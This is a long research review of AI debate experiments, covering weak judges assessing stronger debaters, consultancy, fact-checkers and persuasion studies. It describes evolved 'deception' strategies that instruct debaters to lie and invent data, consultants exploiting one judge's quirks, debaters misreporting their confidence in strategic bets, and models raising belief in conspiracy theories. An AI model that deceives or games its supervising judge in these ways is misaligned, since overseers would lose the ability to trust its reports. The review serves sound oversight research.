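Selecting drafts does not change the debater, but Radhakrishnan had already tried training debaters, using fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 that each gave one speech without seeing the other's. Training rewarded the model in proportion to how strongly the judge preferred its speech. Its Elo rating rose, but stronger debaters did not make the judge noticeably more accurate. Training the judge, however, raised its accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%. Radhakrishnan suspected that models were not yet capable enough for the debaters' skill to matter.

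The next attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), found an effect. The researchers had a small open model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, debate copies of itself over two turns. At each of its turns, the side being trained wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Training then made the model more likely to write speeches like the version that worked better, as measured by the judge's confidence at the end. A separate consultant went through similar training without an opponent.

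Arnesen and colleagues also addressed their judge's gullibility. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, at first agreed with an untrained consultant 72% of the time. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the earlier debates and consultancies until its confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

With this judge, debate training raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, measured on 433 questions. Consultancy training raised the consultant's success rate from 36% to about half, but the judge's accuracy did not change. The decline that Khan and colleagues saw in consultancy did not appear, as one would expect if it came partly from an overly trusting judge. The trained debater beat its earlier self in 82.5% of match-ups, a large improvement in skill for such a small gain in accuracy. Most of what it had learned must therefore have helped it about as much with wrong answers as with right ones.

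The trained debater still learned better habits than the consultant did. It quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The consultant quoted less, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to a different judge, GPT-4o, which had no special training. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the quirks of one judge.

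### Strategies bred for persuasion and for truth

The training and selection studies had not compared rewarding debaters for winning with rewarding them when the judge gets the answer right. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison by evolving written instructions instead of changing the model. The study began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal, and deception, which included instructions to lie and to invent data. In each of 20 generations, the strategies competed in debates over QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, the worse half of each family dropped out, and a model wrote new variants of the survivors.

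Reedi and colleagues evolved one population of strategies for persuasion and another for truth. In the first, a strategy survived if it won debates. For the second, they rated strategies in pairs by how often the judge reached the right answer after hearing both. They ran the experiment with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes and with 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions, then tested the best strategies on new questions.

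Strategies selected for truth usually scored higher on the questions used to select them. On new questions, strategies selected for persuasion lost less accuracy, by up to about 14 percentage points, and often matched or beat the others. This is encouraging for a supervisor who has no answer key. But the benefit was clearest with very few questions, where it is easy to find a strategy that happens to suit those stories. With 100 questions and the middle-sized model, selecting for truth did slightly better. The results are therefore stronger evidence of overfitting to a small sample than of persuasion being a better guide to the truth.

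Reedi and colleagues also found that strategies with higher Elo ratings produced more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. It comes from the smallest model and ten questions, and may be inflated because it includes a family of strategies that they deliberately kept bad. In a run with the same model and 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of the generations, but the deception family overtook it in the last two. Selection for winning did not eliminate deceptive strategies, so Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only objective. The result doesn't show that lies had begun to beat the truth, because a strategy's rating covers debates on both sides.

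### Evidence without refutation

Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation, which the theory of debate depends on, affected the judge's verdicts. They compared debate with three versions of consultancy that add the features of debate one at a time, and averaged the results over training.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, scored separately and then compared | 72% |
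| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Letting the judge weigh a case for each answer accounted for seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate. The other two may not come from replies either, since the debate result used models trained against an opponent, while the other results used models trained as consultants. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates.

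Other experiments had similar results. Khan and colleagues tried debates of up to six rounds. Model judges did best after one or two, and weaker judges got worse with more. Elasky and colleagues found that, on problems the judge can read for itself, removing everything after the opening speeches left at least 94% of verdicts unchanged. In practice, then, these debates work more like feature debate, in which each side reveals the facts that suit it, than like the prime-counting game, in which Bob tracks down Alice's error.

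Quotations are very important when the judge cannot see the text. Khan and colleagues reran their debates with only quotations and with only arguments. Without quotations, the judge was less accurate because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. With quotations alone, the judge was much more accurate than with both quotations and arguments, so on balance the debaters' own arguments helped the false side. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with people, whose accuracy did not improve when they read arguments as well as quotations.

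Accuracy also depended on how the judge used the labels marking quotations as verified or unverified. Under Khan and colleagues' first instructions, the judge gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. They rewrote the instructions to stress the difference, then tested the judge by changing the labels. Accuracy dropped sharply when they marked the true side's quotations as unverified, and rose when they marked the false side's quotations that way.

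The choice of questions adds to the true side's advantage in evidence. Everyone who had time to read the story agreed on the answer, so the text must support it clearly. A more capable debater is better at finding that support, which may be enough to explain why the truth advantage grew with skill. If so, the result would be less applicable to the many questions that have no text to settle them and no program to check the evidence. Khan and colleagues accept this limitation and expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence that the judge can verify, such as trusted sources or experimental data.

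### Debaters that concede

Khan and colleagues saw signs that honesty training hampers the false side. Debaters and consultants with the wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. A concession makes the judge look accurate but gives no evidence about whether debate works. In one trial, they advised the debater with the wrong answer on how to deceive, and the judge's accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

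The researchers gave both sides identical instructions apart from the answer to defend. They adjusted those instructions to raise win rates rather than accuracy, because a debater that gives up loses. They also chose QuALITY partly because a long story offers something to quote in favour of either answer. In tests of general knowledge such as MMLU, models assigned the wrong answer struggled to build any plausible case and gave up more often.

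Honesty training could still explain part of the truth advantage, but it explains the advantage's growth less well. Selecting the most persuasive draft should discard drafts that concede, which helps the false side most. If reluctance to lie were the main source of the advantage, more selection should have reduced it. Arnesen and colleagues also trained debaters to defend wrong answers, rewarding them for convincing the judge, and the judge's accuracy still improved. Honesty training could still explain differences between models, since their developers trained them in different ways. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work with models that are willing to deceive.

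### A fact-checker with few answers

The quotation program checks everything, but a real supervisor might only be able to check a few claims. One small experiment suggests that checking a few can be worse than checking none. *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a proposal on the research-funding site Manifund, describes the experiment and includes a request for money to extend it.

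The experimenter had a model write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and questions about them, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy. Two copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters read the description and debated. The judge, which was either the same model or a much smaller one, could not see the description, but it could ask a fact-checking model whether the text supported a particular claim, contradicted it or didn't address it.

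| Claims the judge could check | False side wins, large judge | False side wins, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one or two checks than with none. The large judge recovered with more checks and made no mistakes with 20, though that test covered only 39 debates.

Two kinds of error explain most of the harm. In the first, the judge checked a claim by the honest debater that was true in substance, and the fact-checker rejected it over a detail. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text said that the government had paid and did not mention a dispute. The fact-checker should have replied that the text didn't address the claim, but it answered no, which made the honest debater look like a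 liar. This kind of error was the more common one for the large judge, and a better fact-checker might prevent it.

The small judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater was also right about the question. A better fact-checker wouldn't help, because the answer was already correct. The misattributed quotation about Paul in Tangier misled its judge in a similar way.

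According to the proposal itself, these failures may be artefacts of the design. The result with no checks is also odd, because the large judge was right 98% of the time even though the false side was free to invent facts. The judge may have been able to tell which answer was right from the answers alone. In the blockade question, the right answer included a specific figure for lost toll revenue, and the wrong one had no figures. The experiment did not include a judge that saw only the question and the two answers, so it is unclear how much the debates contributed to the 98%.

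## Debates over problems the judge can read

When debaters have read a story that the judge can't see, they can show the judge a passage that settles the question. When the judge can see everything the debaters see, they can help only by reasoning better than the judge does. Supervisors of advanced AI will often be in this second situation, where they can read every line of a program a model wrote and still miss the mistake in it.

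### Smaller gains in 2024

Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with nine sets of questions, six of which had no text hidden from the judge. Those six covered school mathematics, logic, popular misconceptions, university subjects and graduate-level science, and one used images. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy on every kind of question. But consultancy is easy to outperform, because half the consultants defend a wrong answer and nobody contradicts them. Improving on the judge's unaided answer is harder. When a text was hidden from the judge, debates improved accuracy for every judge except the weakest. On text questions with no hidden text, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. Kenton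 and colleagues put most weight on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, was probably not capable enough to learn from a debate, and the strongest was the same model as the debaters.

Every debater was still more persuasive with the right answer than with the wrong one. However, a judge that already leans towards the right answer will produce that result whatever the debaters say. The advantage also didn't clearly grow with the debaters' ratings on these questions, whereas it did in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates.

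Kenton and colleagues then read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. Half were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12 the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use it. The other 12 debates were about popular misconceptions, and in six of them the question was ambiguous enough for the debater defending the false answer to interpret it in its own favour. In the hidden-text debates that went wrong, unlike the logic puzzles, the honest debater had often missed the best evidence.

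A small replication with grade-school maths problems had similar results. The researchers generated wrong answers with supporting arguments for 100 problems, and seven models debated the problems before four judges. The judges did only slightly better in debate than in consultancy and did not consistently improve on their unaided answers. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

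One reason may be that persuasiveness partly reflected the judges' preferences. As judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave its highest rating to itself, and Llama 2 7B gave its highest to the larger Llama 2 13B. Both rated these debaters above GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were much more capable. If a debater wins because the judge prefers its style, its wins need not depend on whether it is arguing for the correct answer.

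### Letting models choose their side

Assigning sides to debaters causes an extra problem when the right answer is easy to see. One project had people with no programming experience judge debates about what a piece of code would output. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the researchers dropped the project mainly because they could not get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

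Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at cases where a model happened to be defending the answer it would have chosen itself. In those cases, a lone consultant convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting the wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting the right ones.

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported a study in which models wrote and defended their own solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, and judges were usually at least as accurate when they saw only the solutions. In one version, two copies of GPT-5 mini each wrote a program and argued about both, and a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, judged whether to accept both programs, one or neither. When both programs failed their tests, 11% of the judge's verdicts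 were correct after a debate, compared with 62% after separate consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

Elasky and colleagues later blamed the benchmark instead. They reviewed its 1,140 tasks and found faulty tests, ambiguous instructions or similar problems in 646. One task asked for a series of values covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten values and the judge accepted both programs, but the test required nine, so the benchmark counted the judge as endorsing two wrong answers. Bad tests don't explain the results on the puzzles, though, where the speeches also added nothing to what the judge could learn from the solutions.

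### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues' next experiment, published in May 2026, used problems with more reliable answer keys. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with it and explains why. The two then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges. In consultancy, the comparison format, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither format requires a model to defend an answer it would otherwise reject, so consultancy is a fairer baseline than it was in the earlier experiments.

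The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In an ARC puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids and produce a new grid exactly. The judges were clearly weaker than the debaters. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%.

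Accuracy can be misleading here because most of the solutions were correct. If 60 out of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 60% accurate without having checked anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which averages two scores, one for how well the judge identifies right solutions and one for wrong solutions. Each score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}.$$

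For right solutions, TP is the number the judge accepts, FN is the number it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.75 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.375. A judge that accepts 50 of the 60 right solutions and 10 of the 40 wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.79.

In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added olympiad-style mathematics and reported the macro-F1 for every format.

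| Debater and judge | Problems | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
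| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of the five original pairs and made no measurable difference on the other two. Elasky and colleagues count two of the three maths pairs as successes for debate, but these results are weaker than they look. The gpt-oss judge did just as well without a debate, when it saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant's speeches had made the judge perform worse.

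Mathematics problems are also awkward for testing whether criticism helps a judge. The original version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* explained that models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, even on recent olympiad problems. If a critic finds a real error in such a solution, the judge has a reason to reject a correct answer.

On code and puzzles, most of the improvement over consultancy came from rejecting wrong solutions. Rates calculated from Elasky and colleagues' error counts show that the judge in the larger Qwen pair accepted about 95% of right programs in both formats. It accepted about 61% of wrong programs in consultancy, but only 33% in debate. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong programs therefore rose from about 34 percentage points to about 62. This gap reflects problem difficulty as well as truth's advantage, because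 a model's wrong programs tend to be for harder problems, but the critic clearly made it harder to win with a wrong program. That matters if developers use the verdicts as rewards, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

By contrast, the Opus judge was too quick to reject a solution shown on its own if it couldn't solve the puzzle itself. Adding the critic's first message made it accept 33 percentage points more of the right solutions and about 9 points more of the wrong ones.

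The speeches after the critic's first message did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. In the weakest pair on code, they changed the judge's mind fairly often, moving 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but the judge became no better at telling right programs from wrong ones. Replies may matter more during training. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that an extra round made up for a weaker judge when they trained models through debate.

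### What the critic and the judge have to do

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of summarising it.

To test the critic's ability, they compared the macro-F1 of its agree-or-disagree decisions with the macro-F1 of a judge that saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that benefited, and the judge's score rose to within three points of the critic's. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this alone is not enough for a pair to benefit.

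In one programming task, a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given number $s$, or report that this was impossible. The smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$, but the proposer's program reported impossibility only when $s$ was less than $n$. A judge without a critic traced the sample inputs and a trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge then traced the program with $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, saw that it built a tree with a sum of 5, and rejected it.

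In another debate, between copies of gpt-oss-120B, a correct objection failed to persuade the judge, gpt-oss-20B. The proposer's program gave the wrong output when the input was 0, and the critic named that input. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often they did some checking of their own. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judges did so in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, in both consultancy and debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. Having a critic seems to have made these two judges less likely to check for themselves.

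It is hard to tell how much each condition matters, because both held in three pairs and neither held in two. Those three pairs were also the most capable, so general ability could explain the pattern too. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation a hypothesis.

They have better evidence about the critic's ability because they also changed the judge while keeping the debates the same. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen judge on code, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3. The new judge was no better in debate, but it was much better at assessing a solution without a critic.

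Debate's lead also depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through its own test. This sometimes led the smaller Qwen judge to invent bugs in correct programs. Simpler instructions improved its consultancy verdicts and cut debate's lead to 7 points. With the stronger judge and the simpler instructions, the lead was 2 points, which could be chance.

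The evidence that judges need to check the critic's claims is less convincing. One model reviewed the reasoning, and no person checked its labels. Elasky and colleagues also found that judges identified far fewer cases correctly when the critic was wrong. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues concede that much of the benefit probably comes from the judge "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic. If so, the judge that appeared to check almost everything often adopted the critic's opinion.

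### Whether this is debate

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments commented on the post that the method did not sound adversarial and that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader". He thought research on supervising stronger models needs to test models that are trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial. They had chosen it to make the comparison with consultancy fair, and they plan to train models in both this format and a zero-sum one.

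The same reader worried that macro-F1 favoured debate. A judge that guesses at random scores higher if it accepts half the solutions than if it accepts 90% of them, and judges accept more in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues calculated that, on the larger Qwen pair's programs, random judges with the same acceptance rates would score about 1 point differently in debate and consultancy, compared with the 14 points observed. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of right solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. Debate still did better on all five pairs they had counted as successes.

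The objection about adversarial debate is more serious. The instructions called the exchange a collaborative review and told the critic that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct. Most proposers with wrong solutions had made honest mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that an honest, capable critic can help a weaker judge catch a stronger model's errors. It is much weaker evidence about whether truth would win against a model trying to deceive the judge, because a judge that adopts the critic's opinion would do badly if the critic were a capable liar.

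The critics' mistakes suggest that a liar would have a better chance with code than with puzzles. Critics objected to a correct solution in less than 2% of all cases on puzzles and in 3% to 11% on code, where they had usually traced the program incorrectly. One critic left out a step that updates a counter, concluded that a correct program would fail, and repeated the trace after the proposer pointed out the missing step. Elasky and colleagues think that a false objection to a puzzle solution is hard to make plausible because the judge can compare it with several worked examples, but that a false account of what a program does can easily fool a judge that doesn't run it.

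## Whether the advantage comes from truth or from what the model believes

In most of the debates described so far, the model defending the right answer would also have given that answer by itself. The truth of the answer may therefore have contributed nothing, because if models argue better for what they believe, and most of what they believe is true, the right side will usually win even if truth itself gives no advantage.

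Some arithmetic shows how large an advantage belief could produce alone. Suppose two copies of a model debate, the side the model believes wins with probability $b$, and nothing else affects the result. If the model believes the right answer to a share $a$ of the questions, then

$$\text{judge accuracy} = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

In a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the debater model chose the right answer to 84% of text questions with no hidden source. If two copies of the model debated these questions and the side it preferred won 80% of the time, the judge would be right 70% of the time, even though being right helped neither copy. On harder questions, where the model chose correctly only 30% of the time, the same win rate would reduce the judge's accuracy to 38%. Debate would still reveal what the model believes, which is useful if the model might otherwise lie, but it would not correct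 a mistake that both copies share.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where a model defends either a false answer it believes or a true answer it would have rejected. Kenton and colleagues came close to the first case by having models defend answers they had chosen themselves. Without an opponent, the models convinced judges of wrong answers about as often as right ones, which fits the belief explanation. Judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers when the model had an opponent, which suggests that truth gives some advantage beyond belief in debate, unless the judges already knew some of the answers.

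### Questions with no right answer

Another approach is to remove truth as a factor and vary only belief. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) does this, starting with 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times and had to take a clear position. The researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

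Every model debated every other model on these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the simultaneous format, both debaters wrote at the same time, each pair argued both sides of every question, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. In the sequential format, the second debater read the first debater's argument before writing its own. The second debater won more often than chance would explain in all but one pairing, so the simultaneous results are more reliable.

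Models tended to choose the side of an imaginary judge. They read a description of this judge before the sequential debates and the consultancies, but the real judge never saw it and had instructions to be objective. Without a description, models rarely abandoned their own views.

All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own views than when they argued against them. Consultants were also more successful when they argued for what they believed, whether they chose the side or the researchers assigned it. Overall ratings in the simultaneous debates ranged from 111 for o3 to −88 for Gemini, but stronger debaters did not necessarily depend less on belief. In the sequential debates, the gap between ratings for defending and opposing their own views was fairly small both for o3 and for Gemini, one of the two weakest debaters. Claude was almost level with o3 when both defended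 their own views, but its overall rating was about 100 points lower because it did much worse when it argued against its own.

These results do not show that belief itself helps a debater. Nearly everyone would give the same answer to some of the supposedly subjective questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications he doesn't have or whether a judge should take a bribe. A model that believes the trainer should be honest has the easier side to defend. Making both debaters argue both sides is fair to them but does not make the sides equally easy to defend. The debate judge probably had its own views too, since it chose the same side in about 85% of the simultaneous debates on a given question, whoever was arguing.

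### Better arguments that lost

Models don't seem to have won with their own views by arguing better for them, because another model, GPT-5-chat, rated those arguments as worse. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of the same question, without saying which side that model believed. GPT-5-chat tended to find the arguments against that model's beliefs clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, and all three differences were highly significant. About 54% of the time, it judged the argument that matched the model's beliefs to be the less aggressive one.

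Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort for models, as it does for people, and that the extra effort may produce more elaborate arguments. They acknowledge that findings from human psychology may not apply to language models. A model may also add more examples and more criticism of its opponent simply because it has the harder case to make.

The two measurements also used different tasks. GPT-5-chat rated individual arguments taken from different debates, while Claude 3.5 Haiku read whole debates and decided which position was right. An argument for taking a bribe can score highly on clarity and still fail to persuade anyone to take one. The ratings are therefore evidence against the idea that models argue more skilfully for what they believe. It seems more likely that the models believed whichever side was easier to defend, or whichever side the judge already favoured.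 However, the ratings came from a single model, which may have rated elaborate writing more highly than its arguments deserved.

### Confidence on both sides

If belief affects who wins, a supervisor might ask the debaters how confident they are. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this with ten models in 60 policy debates. After each of three speeches, each debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. One side has to lose, so the two chances should add up to 100% and the average bet should be 50%.

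The debaters' average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, which they wrote before seeing any opposing argument, to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%. Reading an opponent's case and rebuttal made debaters more confident on average, though it should have made at least one side less confident.

The models grew more confident of winning even when they had no reason to expect a weaker opponent. When they debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponents were equally capable, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it still rose from 50% to 57.1%. Asking them to consider why the other side might win limited the rise further, to about three percentage points.

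Debaters also had reasons to misreport their confidence. Prasad and Nguyen let them write private notes before betting, and in one version of the experiment the opponent could see the bets. When the notes in that version included a numerical estimate, the bet differed from it about a fifth of the time. Some debaters wrote in their notes that they were betting strategically.

A debater can be confident of winning without being confident that its side is right, and these policy questions had no answer key. The more confident of two overconfident debaters may also win more often. Prasad and Nguyen could not check this, because their six AI judges agreed unanimously on only 38.3% of debates and favoured the side opposing the motion in 71.7%. But if both sides report 85% confidence, a supervisor can't use those figures to decide which one to trust.

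### When the listener is a person

Several researchers have measured how well a chatbot persuades people of true and false claims when nobody argues against it. This setting is closer to consultancy than to debate, so the results show how much truth helps a model that has no opponent.

In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), almost 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. A fact-checking model classified 91% of the theories as false. In the first two experiments, the models were allowed to lie, and they raised belief about as much as they lowered it. This was true both of GPT-4o as OpenAI released it and of a version with almost all its safeguards removed, which raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and lowered it by 12.1.

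In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and others talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to another person, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for persuading them.

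In the last of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. On the final question, the adviser always argued against the listener's first answer. Listeners had been about 90% confident in that answer, and it was right half the time.

| Study and persuader | What the figures measure | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues: people | Listeners who adopted the adviser's answer | 65% | 33% |
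| Jones and colleagues: GPT-5 | Listeners who adopted the adviser's answer | 78% | 63% |
| Costello and colleagues: GPT-4o | Change in belief, in points | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Costello and colleagues: GPT-4o told to be accurate | Change in belief, in points | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Liu and colleagues: people | Change in quiz accuracy, in points | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Liu and colleagues: Claude | Change in quiz accuracy, in points | 12.2 | 15.1 |

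For Costello and colleagues, arguing against the theory counts as arguing for the truth.

The human advisers in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment had a clear truth advantage. GPT-5's advantage was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.06$). The difference between the two advantages was not significant either, so the experiment was too small to show that people and models really differ.

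Whether the quiz shows an advantage for truth depends on the measure. Quiz takers agreed with Claude 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong, but this gap overstates the advantage because people who took the quiz alone already got 70.2% right. The table shows the change from that baseline: Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it was wrong and raised it by 12.2 points when it was right. However, there were far fewer wrong answers to correct than right ones to overturn. Claude's net effect was to correct about 41% of the wrong answers (12.2 points out of 29.8) and overturn about 22% of the right ones (15.1 out of 70.2). Some advantage for truth remains by that count, though people may also have held their right answers more firmly.

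Listeners' confidence mattered in Jones and colleagues' experiments. They pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the listener, who could not tell from the model's earlier conversations, if there were any, whether its current claim was true. The models succeeded 81% of the time with true claims and 71% with false ones. The estimated advantage of true claims was only about one percentage point for listeners who were 50% confident in their first answer, but 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Most of the advantage came from listeners whose first answer was right, who were harder to mislead the more confident they were. This may explain why Costello and colleagues, who asked people for theories they were unsure about, found no consistent advantage.

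The listener's prior knowledge doesn't fully explain truth's advantage, because the advantage disappeared when the model gave an answer without arguing for it. In one of Jones and colleagues' comparisons, conversations persuaded people of 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones, while hints that only stated an answer persuaded them of 25% and 32%. Something in the conversation must have helped people tell true answers from false ones, but they didn't use it to decide which assistant to trust. Unless the researchers told them the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive on the next question as one that had always been right.

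Models can also sound certain whether or not they are right. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" at a higher rate than people did. This difference statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead over human persuaders, but the researchers did not vary the wording to test whether it was the cause.

### Whether belief helps the persuader

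The conspiracy results are a problem for the belief explanation too. GPT-4o would presumably reject most of these theories if asked directly, so both truth and belief should have made it better at arguing against them, but it was about equally persuasive in both directions. If models do argue better for what they believe, the effect was too small to detect in the average change in participants' beliefs. However, very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theories. With the version without safeguards, participants' belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of those conversations, compared with 7% when the model argued for the theories.

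Instructing the model to be accurate made much more difference. It cut the model's success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and barely affected its success against them. The model did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and its arguments were less effective in the rest. Truth gained an advantage here because the instruction ruled out some ways of arguing for the theories, though a model can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

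Developers can build in a similar restriction, but most of the newer models that Costello and colleagues tested had no effective one. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in most of the conversations where it was told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

The most direct evidence on truth and belief comes from Jones and colleagues' human advisers. They had answered every question themselves before the researchers told them which side to argue, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. The results for the final question cover all four combinations:

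| The adviser argued for | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Their own first answer | 56% | 43% |
| The answer they had first rejected | 74% | 26% |

Advisers were about equally successful overall whether they argued for their own answer (50%) or against it (48%). Those who defended a true answer they had rejected did best, the opposite of what the belief explanation predicts. Belief seems to have helped only with false answers, where advisers who had made the mistake themselves were more convincing than those who had originally answered correctly.

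These figures come from only 123 conversations split four ways, so the individual percentages are uncertain. In another comparison in the same paper, advisers defending the truth did about equally well whether they had first answered the question wrong (57%) or right (55%). Advisers may also have changed their minds between giving their first answer and arguing. An adviser who has to find reasons for a correct answer may realise that it is correct and then argue for it sincerely.

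Jones and colleagues could not make the same comparison for models, because the true answer was always the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. The comparison would require questions that the model gets wrong, with some copies defending the wrong answer and others defending the correct one.

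## Judges with wrong beliefs and a weakness for rhetoric

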